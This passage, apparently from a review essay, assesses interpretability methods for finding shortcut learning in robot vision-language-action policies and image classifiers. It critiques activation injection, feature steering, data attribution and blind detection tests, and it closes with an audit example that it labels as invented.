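Even in the eight unsuccessful trials of the second test, the arm first reached for the toy and turned elsewhere only after failing to grasp it.

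The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the injected policy went to the old position and closed its gripper on nothing. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. They conclude that the injected activations contain a "coordinate-bound motor program", a movement tied to places in the workspace. They also conclude that this explains why policies such as those in the LIBERO-PRO tests fail when objects move.

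### What the last layers would do in any policy

This conclusion does not follow, because the injection overwrites the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. Suppose a policy locates the toy correctly in its early layers, and its last layers hold the resulting movement, "move 30 cm to the left". If researchers record the activations in those last layers and inject them after moving the toy, the arm will still go 30 cm to the left. A policy with a good concept of the toy would therefore fail this test just like one that had only memorised a place.

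The arithmetic of flow matching makes this exact. In the recorded rollout, the action expert's predicted changes turned random noise $\varepsilon_A$ into the action $a_A$, so they added up to $a_A-\varepsilon_A$. Overwriting the last layer on every pass makes the network predict the same changes again, so if it starts from new noise $\varepsilon_B$, the result is

$$a=\varepsilon_B+(a_A-\varepsilon_A)=a_A+(\varepsilon_B-\varepsilon_A)$$

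This formula doesn't depend on scene B. If the researchers also reuse the original noise, the action is exactly $a_A$, which Grant and colleagues confirmed in simulation. They reused the noise on the real arm too, so the injected arm was in effect playing back a recording and would be expected to go to the recorded position every time, as it did 50 times out of 50.

Without injection, the same arm reached the moved object when given the corresponding instruction, though Grant and colleagues do not report the number of these trials. The policy could therefore use an object's current position. They use this result to show that the injected activations caused the arm to go to the old location, but it also means the arm's behaviour under injection is a poor guide to how the policy normally chooses a destination.

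In another experiment, they blended the recorded activations with the live ones at two consecutive layers. If the second layer mostly passes on what it receives, blending at half strength leaves only about a quarter of the live signal, since $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. At that strength, the arm followed the injected task in 34 of 35 episodes. Blending at quarter strength leaves a little over half of the live signal by the same estimate, and the arm followed the injected task in only four of 35 episodes. This is roughly what we would expect if the arm follows whichever signal is stronger, so the half-strength result need not mean that a stored movement easily overpowers the live scene.

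Grant and colleagues predict that more varied fine-tuning data will make a policy harder to override. They tested the quantity of data rather than its variety, and π0.5 followed the injected task in 54 of 54 episodes whether they had fine-tuned it on 168 demonstrations or 1,693. If the injection fixes the output regardless of the scene, variety should make no difference either. A more informative control would repeat the simulated experiment with a policy that already follows moved objects.

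The claim about coordinates has two further limits. Grant and colleagues never shifted the whole scene together, so they acknowledge that the movement might depend on positions relative to the scene instead of absolute ones. π0.5's actions in LIBERO are also displacements, so replaying them from the same starting pose would lead to the same place even if the network never represented that place.

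The injection experiments show that the action expert's late activations are enough to determine a movement, and that their content matters. The evidence that policies go to remembered places comes from tests that moved objects without injecting activations.

### Instructions the policy can read but does not follow

Grant and colleagues tested how much the words of an instruction matter, using probes and altered prompts. They report that a probe on the late layers of each VLA identified the type of prompt, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy, but their detailed results list this test only for π0.5, at 99.3%. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% with the ordinary instruction. They conclude that π0.5 does not follow the meaning of instructions.

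The probe result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the word "don't" is part of the input, and Ahmed and colleagues found that even an untrained copy of π0.5 passes on much of its input in readable form. The arm's behaviour is better evidence, but 30 trials is a small sample, and LIBERO contains no demonstrations of refraining from a task. A policy could fail to understand "don't" and still use the rest of the instruction, by recognising "pick up the soup" within the negated sentence and carrying it out.

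Other results suggest that π0.5 does use the rest. With an empty instruction, its success fell from 92.6% to 5.8% on the Goal suite and from 91.0% to 31.6% on Object. Grant and colleagues also found that changing the object's name had no significant effect on where the arm finished, and inferred that the name does not determine where the arm goes. This seems to conflict with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that π0.5 usually goes to the named object's old place. The choice of measurement may explain the conflict, because every Object task ends at the basket and the arm's final position therefore doesn't show which object it reached for first.

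In another experiment, Grant and colleagues changed the goal in an early layer and let the later layers compute the movement. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words and recorded how the backbone's activations differed from those with the true instruction. They then added this difference, as a single direction, to the activations at the instruction's position in layer 2. The table gives π0.5's results on the Goal suite.

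| Prompt and edit | Chosen task completed, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 |
| Filler words only | 12 |
| Filler words plus the direction for the chosen task | 113 |
| Filler words plus a random direction of the same size | 6 |
| Filler words plus the direction for another task | 2 |

Similar edits worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T but not on OpenVLA-OFT. These results show that the instruction creates a signal that selects the task, and that most of these policies act on it. Because the objects were in their usual places, the signal could still represent either "the bowl" or "the place where the bowl is". Moving the bowl while adding the direction would help distinguish these, because the later layers could use the new scene.

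### Neurons for speed and height

Other researchers changed much smaller parts of a policy's activations. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked with the feed-forward part of each transformer layer, whose output is a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ for the current input, and $w_i$ is a fixed vector that the neuron contributes. These vectors lie in the same space as the model's output, so researchers can compute which words each one makes more likely. For one neuron in the language model that π0 is based on, the top words include "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys". This method requires no extra training data, unlike an SAE.

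Häon and colleagues grouped neurons whose top words related to moving fast, slow, up or down. They then fixed each group's activations at a chosen value while the policy ran. In OpenVLA on LIBERO's Long suite, fixing the "fast" neurons produced gripper movements 27.73% larger on average than fixing the "slow" neurons. They call the effect consistent, but its size ranged from slightly negative to large across settings.

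They also tested π0-FAST on a real arm, after fine-tuning it on demonstrations that varied in speed or height but whose instructions mentioned neither. Activating "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and activating "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements. Activating "high" or "fast" neurons produced behavior similar to the unedited policy's. These edits had more effect than adding the same words to the instruction. Each condition had only ten rollouts, and in the speed test the robot always executed the unedited action, so the researchers measured only what the edited policy would have done next.

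These results show that some concepts from language pretraining still affect movement. But they concern how the arm moves, and a policy can rely on a shortcut whether it moves quickly or slowly. Jin and colleagues also tried the method on the choice of a target, using neurons for "red" and "yellow" in a version of π0.5. The results for how the arm approached red or yellow chips overlapped with those for random neurons.

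### Features that change at events

Jin and colleagues looked for SAE features tied to events in the robot's behaviour. They used a program that picks the fewest points needed to closely trace the gripper's path with straight lines. These points often fall at grasps, releases and turns. The program groups similar points from different rollouts, then ranks features by how sharply their activity rises, falls or peaks at those points. This method can miss events that don't change the gripper's path, such as an object slipping.

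A policy that fails without a feature could be failing for many reasons, so Jin and colleagues also scaled features up or down. If a feature has strength $z$ and direction $d$, they change the activation $h$ to

$$h'=h+(\alpha-1)\,z\,d$$

where $\alpha=0$ removes the feature, $\alpha=1$ leaves it alone and $\alpha=1.5$ strengthens it by half. At 1.5, one feature in π0.5's action expert raised a bowl's maximum height by 6.1 cm and another by 7.2 cm, and the policy succeeded in all 50 trials. The first of these features came from the random comparison group, so the event ranking had not identified it.

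The effects depend on context. In a later test with a new SAE, a feature raised the bowl by 0.9 cm under the normal instruction but not under an unrelated one, so the researchers do not claim that the feature can produce the movement by itself.

They also compared a selected SAE feature with other directions in π0.5's action expert, changing the activations by the same amount each time. The success rate was 99.0% without an edit, 77.0% when they weakened the SAE feature, 79.5% with a direction from principal component analysis (PCA), and 89.0% with one from a random set. Much of the damage therefore comes from disturbing the action expert at all, and editing the SAE feature was only slightly more harmful than editing the PCA direction. The features also varied between training runs, with at most two of the top five matching when the SAEs were trained with different random seeds.

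Jin and colleagues weakened selected features in a late layer of a policy controlling a real robot, which was told to approach red or yellow chips. This left the arm farther from the correct chips, but they could not reliably make it choose the other colour. Such edits identify parts of the network that a task depends on, but not which cue the policy uses to choose its target.

### Redirecting the arm to another object

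*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (October 2026) reported better control over the target. It uses block-sparse featurizers, which work like SAEs but give each feature a small block of directions (in this paper, three) instead of one. The length of the activation within the block shows how strongly the feature is present, and its position shows which variant of the feature it is. One block can therefore follow a continuous change, such as the gripper opening, that an SAE tends to split across several features.

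The researchers trained these models on about 52 million separate token activations from DROID. They then used a VLA called MolmoAct2, with two objects at opposite ends of a table. The instruction named one object, and the researchers looked for a small set of features that would send the arm to the other. They edited the activations at three sites:

- **The word for the object, in layer 3:** the edit changes what the policy looks for.
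- **The image patches, in layer 7:** the edit changes where it sees each object.
- **The token from which it reads the action, in layer 23:** the edit changes the position it aims for.

As a reference, they replaced the full activations at each site with those from a run aimed at the other object. If this moves the end of the planned reach by $\Delta x_{\text{patch}}$ and editing a few features moves it by $\Delta x_{\text{steer}}$, the recovery score is

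$$R=100\,\frac{\langle\Delta x_{\text{steer}},\Delta x_{\text{patch}}\rangle}{\lVert\Delta x_{\text{patch}}\rVert^2}$$

Suppose full replacement moves the endpoint 20 cm to the right, while the edit moves it 17 cm to the right and 5 cm forward. The score is $100\times(17\times20)/20^2=85$%. The 5 cm forward error does not affect the score. The table gives average scores for 52 comparisons that the researchers had not used to choose the features.

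| Site | Block features edited | Recovery | SAE features edited | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for the object | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image patches | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Action token | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The block features are less compact than they look because each contains three numbers. At the word, 2.15 blocks amount to about 6.5 numbers, compared with 3.5 for the SAE.

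These scores cover only the first planned movement. The researchers also edited the word's activations throughout a complete task, in which the robot had to put an object in a basket. They moved the objects and the basket before every trial. With block features, the robot chose the substituted object in all 60 trials and put it in the basket in 56. With SAE features, it chose that object in 53 trials and put it in the basket in 45.

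This is better evidence of an object concept than the injection into π0.5's last layers. The edit changed the policy's target object, and the remaining layers had to find it in the current scene. If the objects moved far enough, a policy that had only linked each name to a fixed place could not have chosen correctly every time. MolmoAct2 is a different model with different training, so the result does not show that π0.5 has the same ability after fine-tuning on LIBERO.

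Adding one fixed vector to the action token redirected the arm almost fully, even with pairs of objects the researchers had not used to find the vector. The vector therefore seems to encode a position rather than an object at this late site, which helps to interpret the injection experiments. MolmoAct2 can find objects in new places and still have coordinates in its later layers, so coordinates there are not a sign of a shortcut.

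### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

The same researchers used a block feature in layer 9 to find the demonstrations that had taught π0.5 to recover from a failed grasp. The feature was active at 56 of 81 moments when the robot was recovering and at none of 25 moments of successful grasping. They searched DROID for moments when the feature was strongly active and found them in 4,866 of 74,604 episodes.

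They then fine-tuned the base model again, but set the loss to zero for every chunk of actions that overlapped one of these moments. The model still received the images but no longer learned to copy these actions, which made up 1.38% of the action tokens. To test recovery, a person closed the gripper just before a grasp and measured how long the robot took to reopen it. For comparison, the researchers trained other models with a similar number of actions left out, chosen at random or by an influence method adapted from *CUPID*. That method estimates how much each training example contributes to a behaviour.

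| Actions left out of fine-tuning | Average time to reopen the gripper | Success on the ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 s | 90% |
| Chosen at random | 4.34 s | 100% |
| Chosen by influence | 5.74 s | 100% |
| Chosen by the block feature | 12.93 s | 100% |

The times are averages over 15 trials, and the success rates are from 20 trials. Elsewhere, the researchers report an increase from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds over five trials, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both sets of figures show a large delay. The robot still reopened its gripper eventually, so the training had weakened the recovery behaviour without removing it. Since the retrained policy did the ordinary task as well as before, the feature had identified a fairly specific part of the data.

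Researchers could use this method to look for the demonstrations behind a shortcut, but they would first need a feature that tracks the cue. Here, the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted and had labelled examples of it. Leaving the demonstrations they found out of training might not remove the shortcut, because the policy could learn it again if every remaining demonstration still paired the same viewpoint with the same task.

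## Tests of whether the tools find a shortcut

Someone checking an unfamiliar model usually does not know which cue to look for. To test whether a tool would help that person, researchers can train some models with a planted shortcut and others without it, then see whether the tool, or a person using it, can tell them apart. The models without the shortcut show how often the tool gives false positives, which matters because a tool that flagged every model would also flag every model with a shortcut.

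If shortcuts are rare, even a fairly accurate tool will mostly flag models that don't have one. Suppose it flags 80% of models with a shortcut and 20% of models without one, and 10 models in 100 have a shortcut. It will flag 8 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90, so fewer than a third of the flagged models will have a shortcut.

### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested several tools in this way. The networks estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, graded arthritis in X-rays of knees, or named dog breeds. The researchers planted a cue (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of just one category, such as the hands of children before puberty.

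To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the cue to images that the network had placed in other categories. They counted the network as having the shortcut if more than 85% of its answers changed to the cue's category, and as clean if, for every combination of cue and category, fewer than 10% did.

They made attribution maps with plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared maps using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The table gives the results for bone age, with ranges covering the first three methods and figures for guided backpropagation in brackets.

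| Maps compared | Tag | Blur | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on images with the cue, and an ideal map showing only the cue | 0.65–0.67 (0.81) | 0.19–0.21 (0.13) | The map finds the cue |
| Shortcut and clean networks, on images without the cue | 0.35–0.39 (0.75) | 0.24–0.29 (0.64) | Nothing looks wrong |
| Shortcut and clean networks, on images with the cue | 0.51–0.55 (0.68) | 0.47–0.49 (0.51) | False alarms are likely |

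The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they also tended to do so for clean networks, which did not rely on it. In the dog pictures, integrated gradients scored 0.79 against the ideal map for networks that relied on the tag and 0.77 for clean networks. A highlighted tag was therefore almost no help in determining whether a network relied on it.

A person who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps for those images would not reveal the shortcut. The evidence for this is weaker, because a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 is low on their own scale, so the maps did differ. Interpreting that difference requires knowing how much the maps of two clean networks differ, which their tables do not include. The figures for blur also need caution, because another table in the appendix, apparently of the same comparison with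 the ideal map, gives 0.49 to 0.92.

The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept the user chooses. The user collects images showing the concept, and a linear probe finds the direction that separates the network's activations for those images from its activations for other images. TCAV then measures how much a small step in that direction changes the network's score for a category. When the researchers tested the tag, the stripes and the blur as concepts, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand a radiologist would examine, the results for shortcut and clean networks did not differ significantly.

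TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the maps, but testing many concepts to catch an unknown cue would produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, testing 20 irrelevant concepts gives a 64% chance of at least one. A program that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments did not solve the problem either. It isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

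The last tool, influence functions, estimates which training images most affected the network's answer for a given image. If the network relied on a planted cue, more of the top-ranked training images for an image with that cue also contained it. The method worked even for the blur, but only if the user chose an image with the cue and noticed that the training images shared it. More of the top-ranked images also came from the correct category, which could make a network with a shortcut look more trustworthy than one without.

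### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some of them about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Clean, not told | Clean, told | Shortcut, not told | Shortcut, told |
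|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who saw TCAV scores and knew about possible cues rejected the classifier with the shortcut. Maps and TCAV scores also made people who had not been told about the cues more doubtful of this classifier, but not enough to reject it. Their median rating of it fell by one point, while their median rating of the clean classifier did not change. Influential training images lowered both ratings equally, so they seem to have caused general doubt. About half of the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, and specialists might do better.

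*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective even when the cue is unknown. It proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation on this task. Detecting a shortcut requires a measurable difference between explanations, but a person must also notice that difference and understand what it means.

### Tools that propose the cue themselves

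Newer tools try to find shortcuts without a person having to guess the cue. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that proposes a cue, generates or edits images to test it, and revises its explanation if the model's scores don't match. The researchers tested the agent on 130 image models with 18 types of known dependence. For example, one model gave a bird a lower score unless it was on a beach. The agent was not told the answer in advance, a condition under which the older tools had failed.

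The agent's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than descriptions from three other automated methods did. The agent found both cues in 80% of cases when a model required them together, but in only 20% when either cue was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one. There were only five models of each kind.

All 130 models in this test had a planted dependence, so the test can't show how often the agent would report a shortcut in a model that has none. The researchers built the dependence by connecting an object detector to a separate detector for the cue, instead of letting a network learn it from data. That is enough to test a tool that uses only inputs and outputs, but not one that reads activations, because a learned shortcut may be mixed up with everything else the network represents.

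*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested a tool on models with and without learned shortcuts. The study planted five spurious correlations, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The tool clearly named three of the four. For the other, where the cue was wind, it reported a continuous sound. It reported no shortcuts in models that had none. Five correlations are too few to estimate an error rate, but image researchers could copy the design.

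Researchers can also vary how strongly a model depends on the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a coloured patch to varying shares of the dog pictures in a training set, then put the patch on pictures of ships. As the share rose, the network misclassified more of the ships, so a good tool should report more reliance on the patch. In a test with a shortcut planted at rates from 0% to 100%, *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that TCAV failed to track the growing reliance. The paper's own method, which hides the part of the image showing a concept and measures the change in output, did track it, but it still needs a list of concepts to test.

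Most recent work on SAEs for vision models does not include a blind test. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) has AI agents rate the SAE features of a classifier for collapsed lungs. An agent sees the five X-rays on which a feature is most active and rates the feature from 0 (real evidence of the disease) to 10 (clearly spurious). But its instructions include the fact that the study concerns shortcuts and a list of likely cues, such as medical devices and the patient's position. The rating also doesn't establish that the classifier uses the feature, because it concerns only what the feature represents.

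*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for concepts that are strongly connected to a category inside a vision transformer but rarely occur with it in unbiased data. The method requires no human labels, but its examples include ImageNet's hummingbirds and freight cars, for which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found spurious cues. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) uses a watermark as the cue but gives the method a mask showing where the watermark is, so it tests how well researchers can remove a known shortcut, not whether they would have found it.

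### The nearest tests on robot policies

Nobody appears to have published the full test for a robot policy, in which a tool or person must tell policies with a planted shortcut from clean ones without knowing the cue. Xing and colleagues planted shortcuts but identified them by watching the robot. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* examines a policy's activations and finds them organised more by movement than by the scene's appearance. It uses this finding to explain why its training method works, but doesn't test whether someone could use the activations to detect a shortcut.

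*CUPID* comes closer with its bookshelf task, where the background was correlated with the direction in which the robot pulled a book. The method gives a demonstration a low score if it made the actions in failed rollouts more likely, and a high score if it made the actions in successful rollouts more likely. The scores identified harmful demonstrations without anyone specifying that the background mattered. A person would still have had to look through those demonstrations to notice the background.

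Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, tested whether a score for shortcuts follows changes in a policy's behaviour. They make two kinds of edit to the policy's input. Some should leave the action alone, such as adding an object away from the arm's path. Others should change it by a known amount, such as moving the target. If $R$ is the average unwanted response, as a fraction of the normal action, and $S$ is the fraction of the required change that the policy makes, the score is

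$$\text{GroundFscore}=\frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}$$

A policy with $R=0.2$ and $S=0.5$ scores 0.62. One that ignores the input entirely has $R=0$ but also $S=0$, so it scores zero.

The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 in several ways and compared its scores with failures on a real robot. They tested whether an object near the wrist camera would draw the arm away from its target, and whether the robot would still lift after its gripper closed on nothing. Each test had 50 trials.

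| Fine-tuning data | Visual score | Drawn to the wrong object | Movement score | Lifted an empty gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.28 | 68% | 0.19 | 82% |
| With distracting objects added | 0.51 | 36% | 0.21 | 80% |
| With random and failed movements added | 0.29 | 64% | 0.44 | 44% |
| With both, and more detailed instructions | 0.62 | 20% | 0.53 | 24% |

Each change in the data mainly affected the matching score and the matching type of failure, which is good evidence that the scores measure something specific. But the researchers chose the suspected shortcuts beforehand and designed both the edits and the failure tests around them. New policies are easy to score because no rollouts are needed, though the test set requires edited images and expert recordings of the correct action before and after each change.

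### Predicting a failure without finding its cause

Other tools use a policy's activations to predict whether a rollout will fail. *SAFE* (Gu et al., 2025) trains a small network to turn activations from a VLA's last layer into a failure score at each step. The network learns from rollouts labelled as successes or failures, without labels for when a failure occurred. On unfamiliar tasks in simulation, the better of SAFE's two versions had an average AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step, whereas methods that compare ten possible actions slow π0 down by about half.

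A detector can get a high AUC by using a shortcut. Suppose a policy fails in 90% of rollouts on one task and 10% on another, with the same number of rollouts for each. A detector that only recognised the task would have an AUC of 0.9. Testing on tasks left out of the detector's training reduces this risk. For the real robot, the researchers also collected 30 successes and 30 failures per task, so recognising the task would not have helped the detector.

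*SAFE* sets its alarm threshold so that at most a chosen share of successful rollouts, such as 10%, should trigger a false alarm. This guarantee depends on new rollouts resembling those used to set the threshold, which is doubtful when the threshold was set on familiar tasks and the robot is doing an unfamiliar one.

In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla (2026) looked for simpler signals in π0.5 on LIBERO. They trained probes on the action expert to read movement direction and gripper state. The direction probe's confidence predicted failure best, ahead of measures based on attention or on the gripper probe. A comparison with probes trained on random labels showed that the signal depended on meaningful information about direction.

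Neither of these tools identifies the cue a policy relies on. The alarms illustrated in *SAFE* followed events such as a missed grasp, an object slipping or the arm freezing, any of which could have several causes. Low confidence about direction might come from a hidden object, an unfamiliar camera angle or conflicting cues. A policy that follows a shortcut may also move in the wrong direction with high confidence, so its activations could look normal until the gripper misses the object. The detector of Ahmed and colleagues adds named concepts, but they describe the robot's state and actions rather than the cues behind them. *VLAConf* (2026) estimates the probability of success, which also doesn't identify the cause of a failure.

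### A constructed audit

The following example and its results are invented. During training, a cup always stood on the left when the robot used camera A and on the right when it used camera B. The policy succeeds in 95% of trials with these pairings. When the pairings are crossed, as in the tests by Xing and colleagues, it succeeds in 10%. The camera view may determine which side the arm goes to, or the policy may rely on the cup's position but detect the cup poorly where it never appeared from that camera during training. An auditor runs 100 crossed trials, of which 90 fail, and then runs three more tests.

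| Test | If the camera drives the choice | If the policy sees badly | Cost | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record where the failed reaches end | 85 of 90 end on the side paired with the camera in training | 36 of 90 end there, and the rest miss narrowly or stop short | Under two hours of robot time, at a minute per trial | The arm favours one side whatever the camera |
| Make attribution maps of the first movement | Table edges and background matter most, and hiding the cup changes little | The cup matters in matched scenes, but the map is faint and scattered in crossed ones | About 17 minutes of computing for 200 maps, plus labelling the regions | The background helps even a sound policy work out the viewpoint |
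| Train a probe to read the cup's side | 96% correct in crossed scenes | 55% correct in crossed scenes | Several hundred labelled images and access to activations | The probe finds information that the policy does not use |
| Swap the activations that distinguish the cameras, in 50 matched scenes | The arm goes to the wrong side in 46 | The arm goes to the wrong side in 3, but may be less accurate | Access to activations, a search for the right layer, and 100 trials including controls | A sound policy also needs to know the viewpoint |

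The auditor should start with the failed reaches, because those trials are already done. Suppose failures end on the camera's side 95% of the time if the camera drives the choice, and 40% of the time if the policy has poor vision. If nine of the first ten failures end on the camera's side, that result is about 200 times as likely under the first explanation. The auditor should also check that the errors change sides with the camera, to rule out an arm that simply favours the left.

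The maps should cover the first movement, when the arm goes to one side, because under either explanation the policy must use the cup's pixels later to guide the gripper. Even during the first movement, a high score for the background is weak evidence of a shortcut. A sound policy also uses the background to infer the viewpoint, which it needs to convert the cup's position in the image into a position for the arm. The Nuisance Mass Ratio from *Embodied Interpretability* would count that legitimate use against the policy.

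The probe's training data must include crossed scenes. In matched scenes, "cup on the left" and "camera A" are always true together, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the camera. A separate probe for the camera would probably succeed under both explanations, so it could not distinguish them. Both explanations could also be partly true, if the policy never learned to locate the cup because the camera was enough to choose a side. Failed reaches would then end on the camera's side, and a probe for the cup's side would do little better than chance.

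For the swap, the auditor takes a scene with the cup on the left under camera A and sets only the part of the activations that distinguishes the cameras to its value for camera B. The control is a random change of the same size. The swap has to happen before the policy computes its movement, because a later swap may only replay a recorded movement, as in the injections by Grant and colleagues. Finding the right layer takes many trials, and approximating the swaps takes less compute but can mislead. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) found that one such approximation was reliable for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5.

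A sound policy may also miss the cup after the swap, because it now misjudges the viewpoint. The auditor can check for this by moving the cup five centimetres and repeating the swap. The end of the reach should move too if the policy is using the cup's position, but should stay where it was if the destination depends only on the camera.

All four tests depend on someone suspecting the camera. With only matched scenes, the auditor would see a 95% success rate, maps that highlight the cup as the gripper approaches it, and a probe that seems to decode the cup's position. A failure detector might give the first warning if somebody happened to move a camera, and the auditor could then look for what the flagged scenes had in common.
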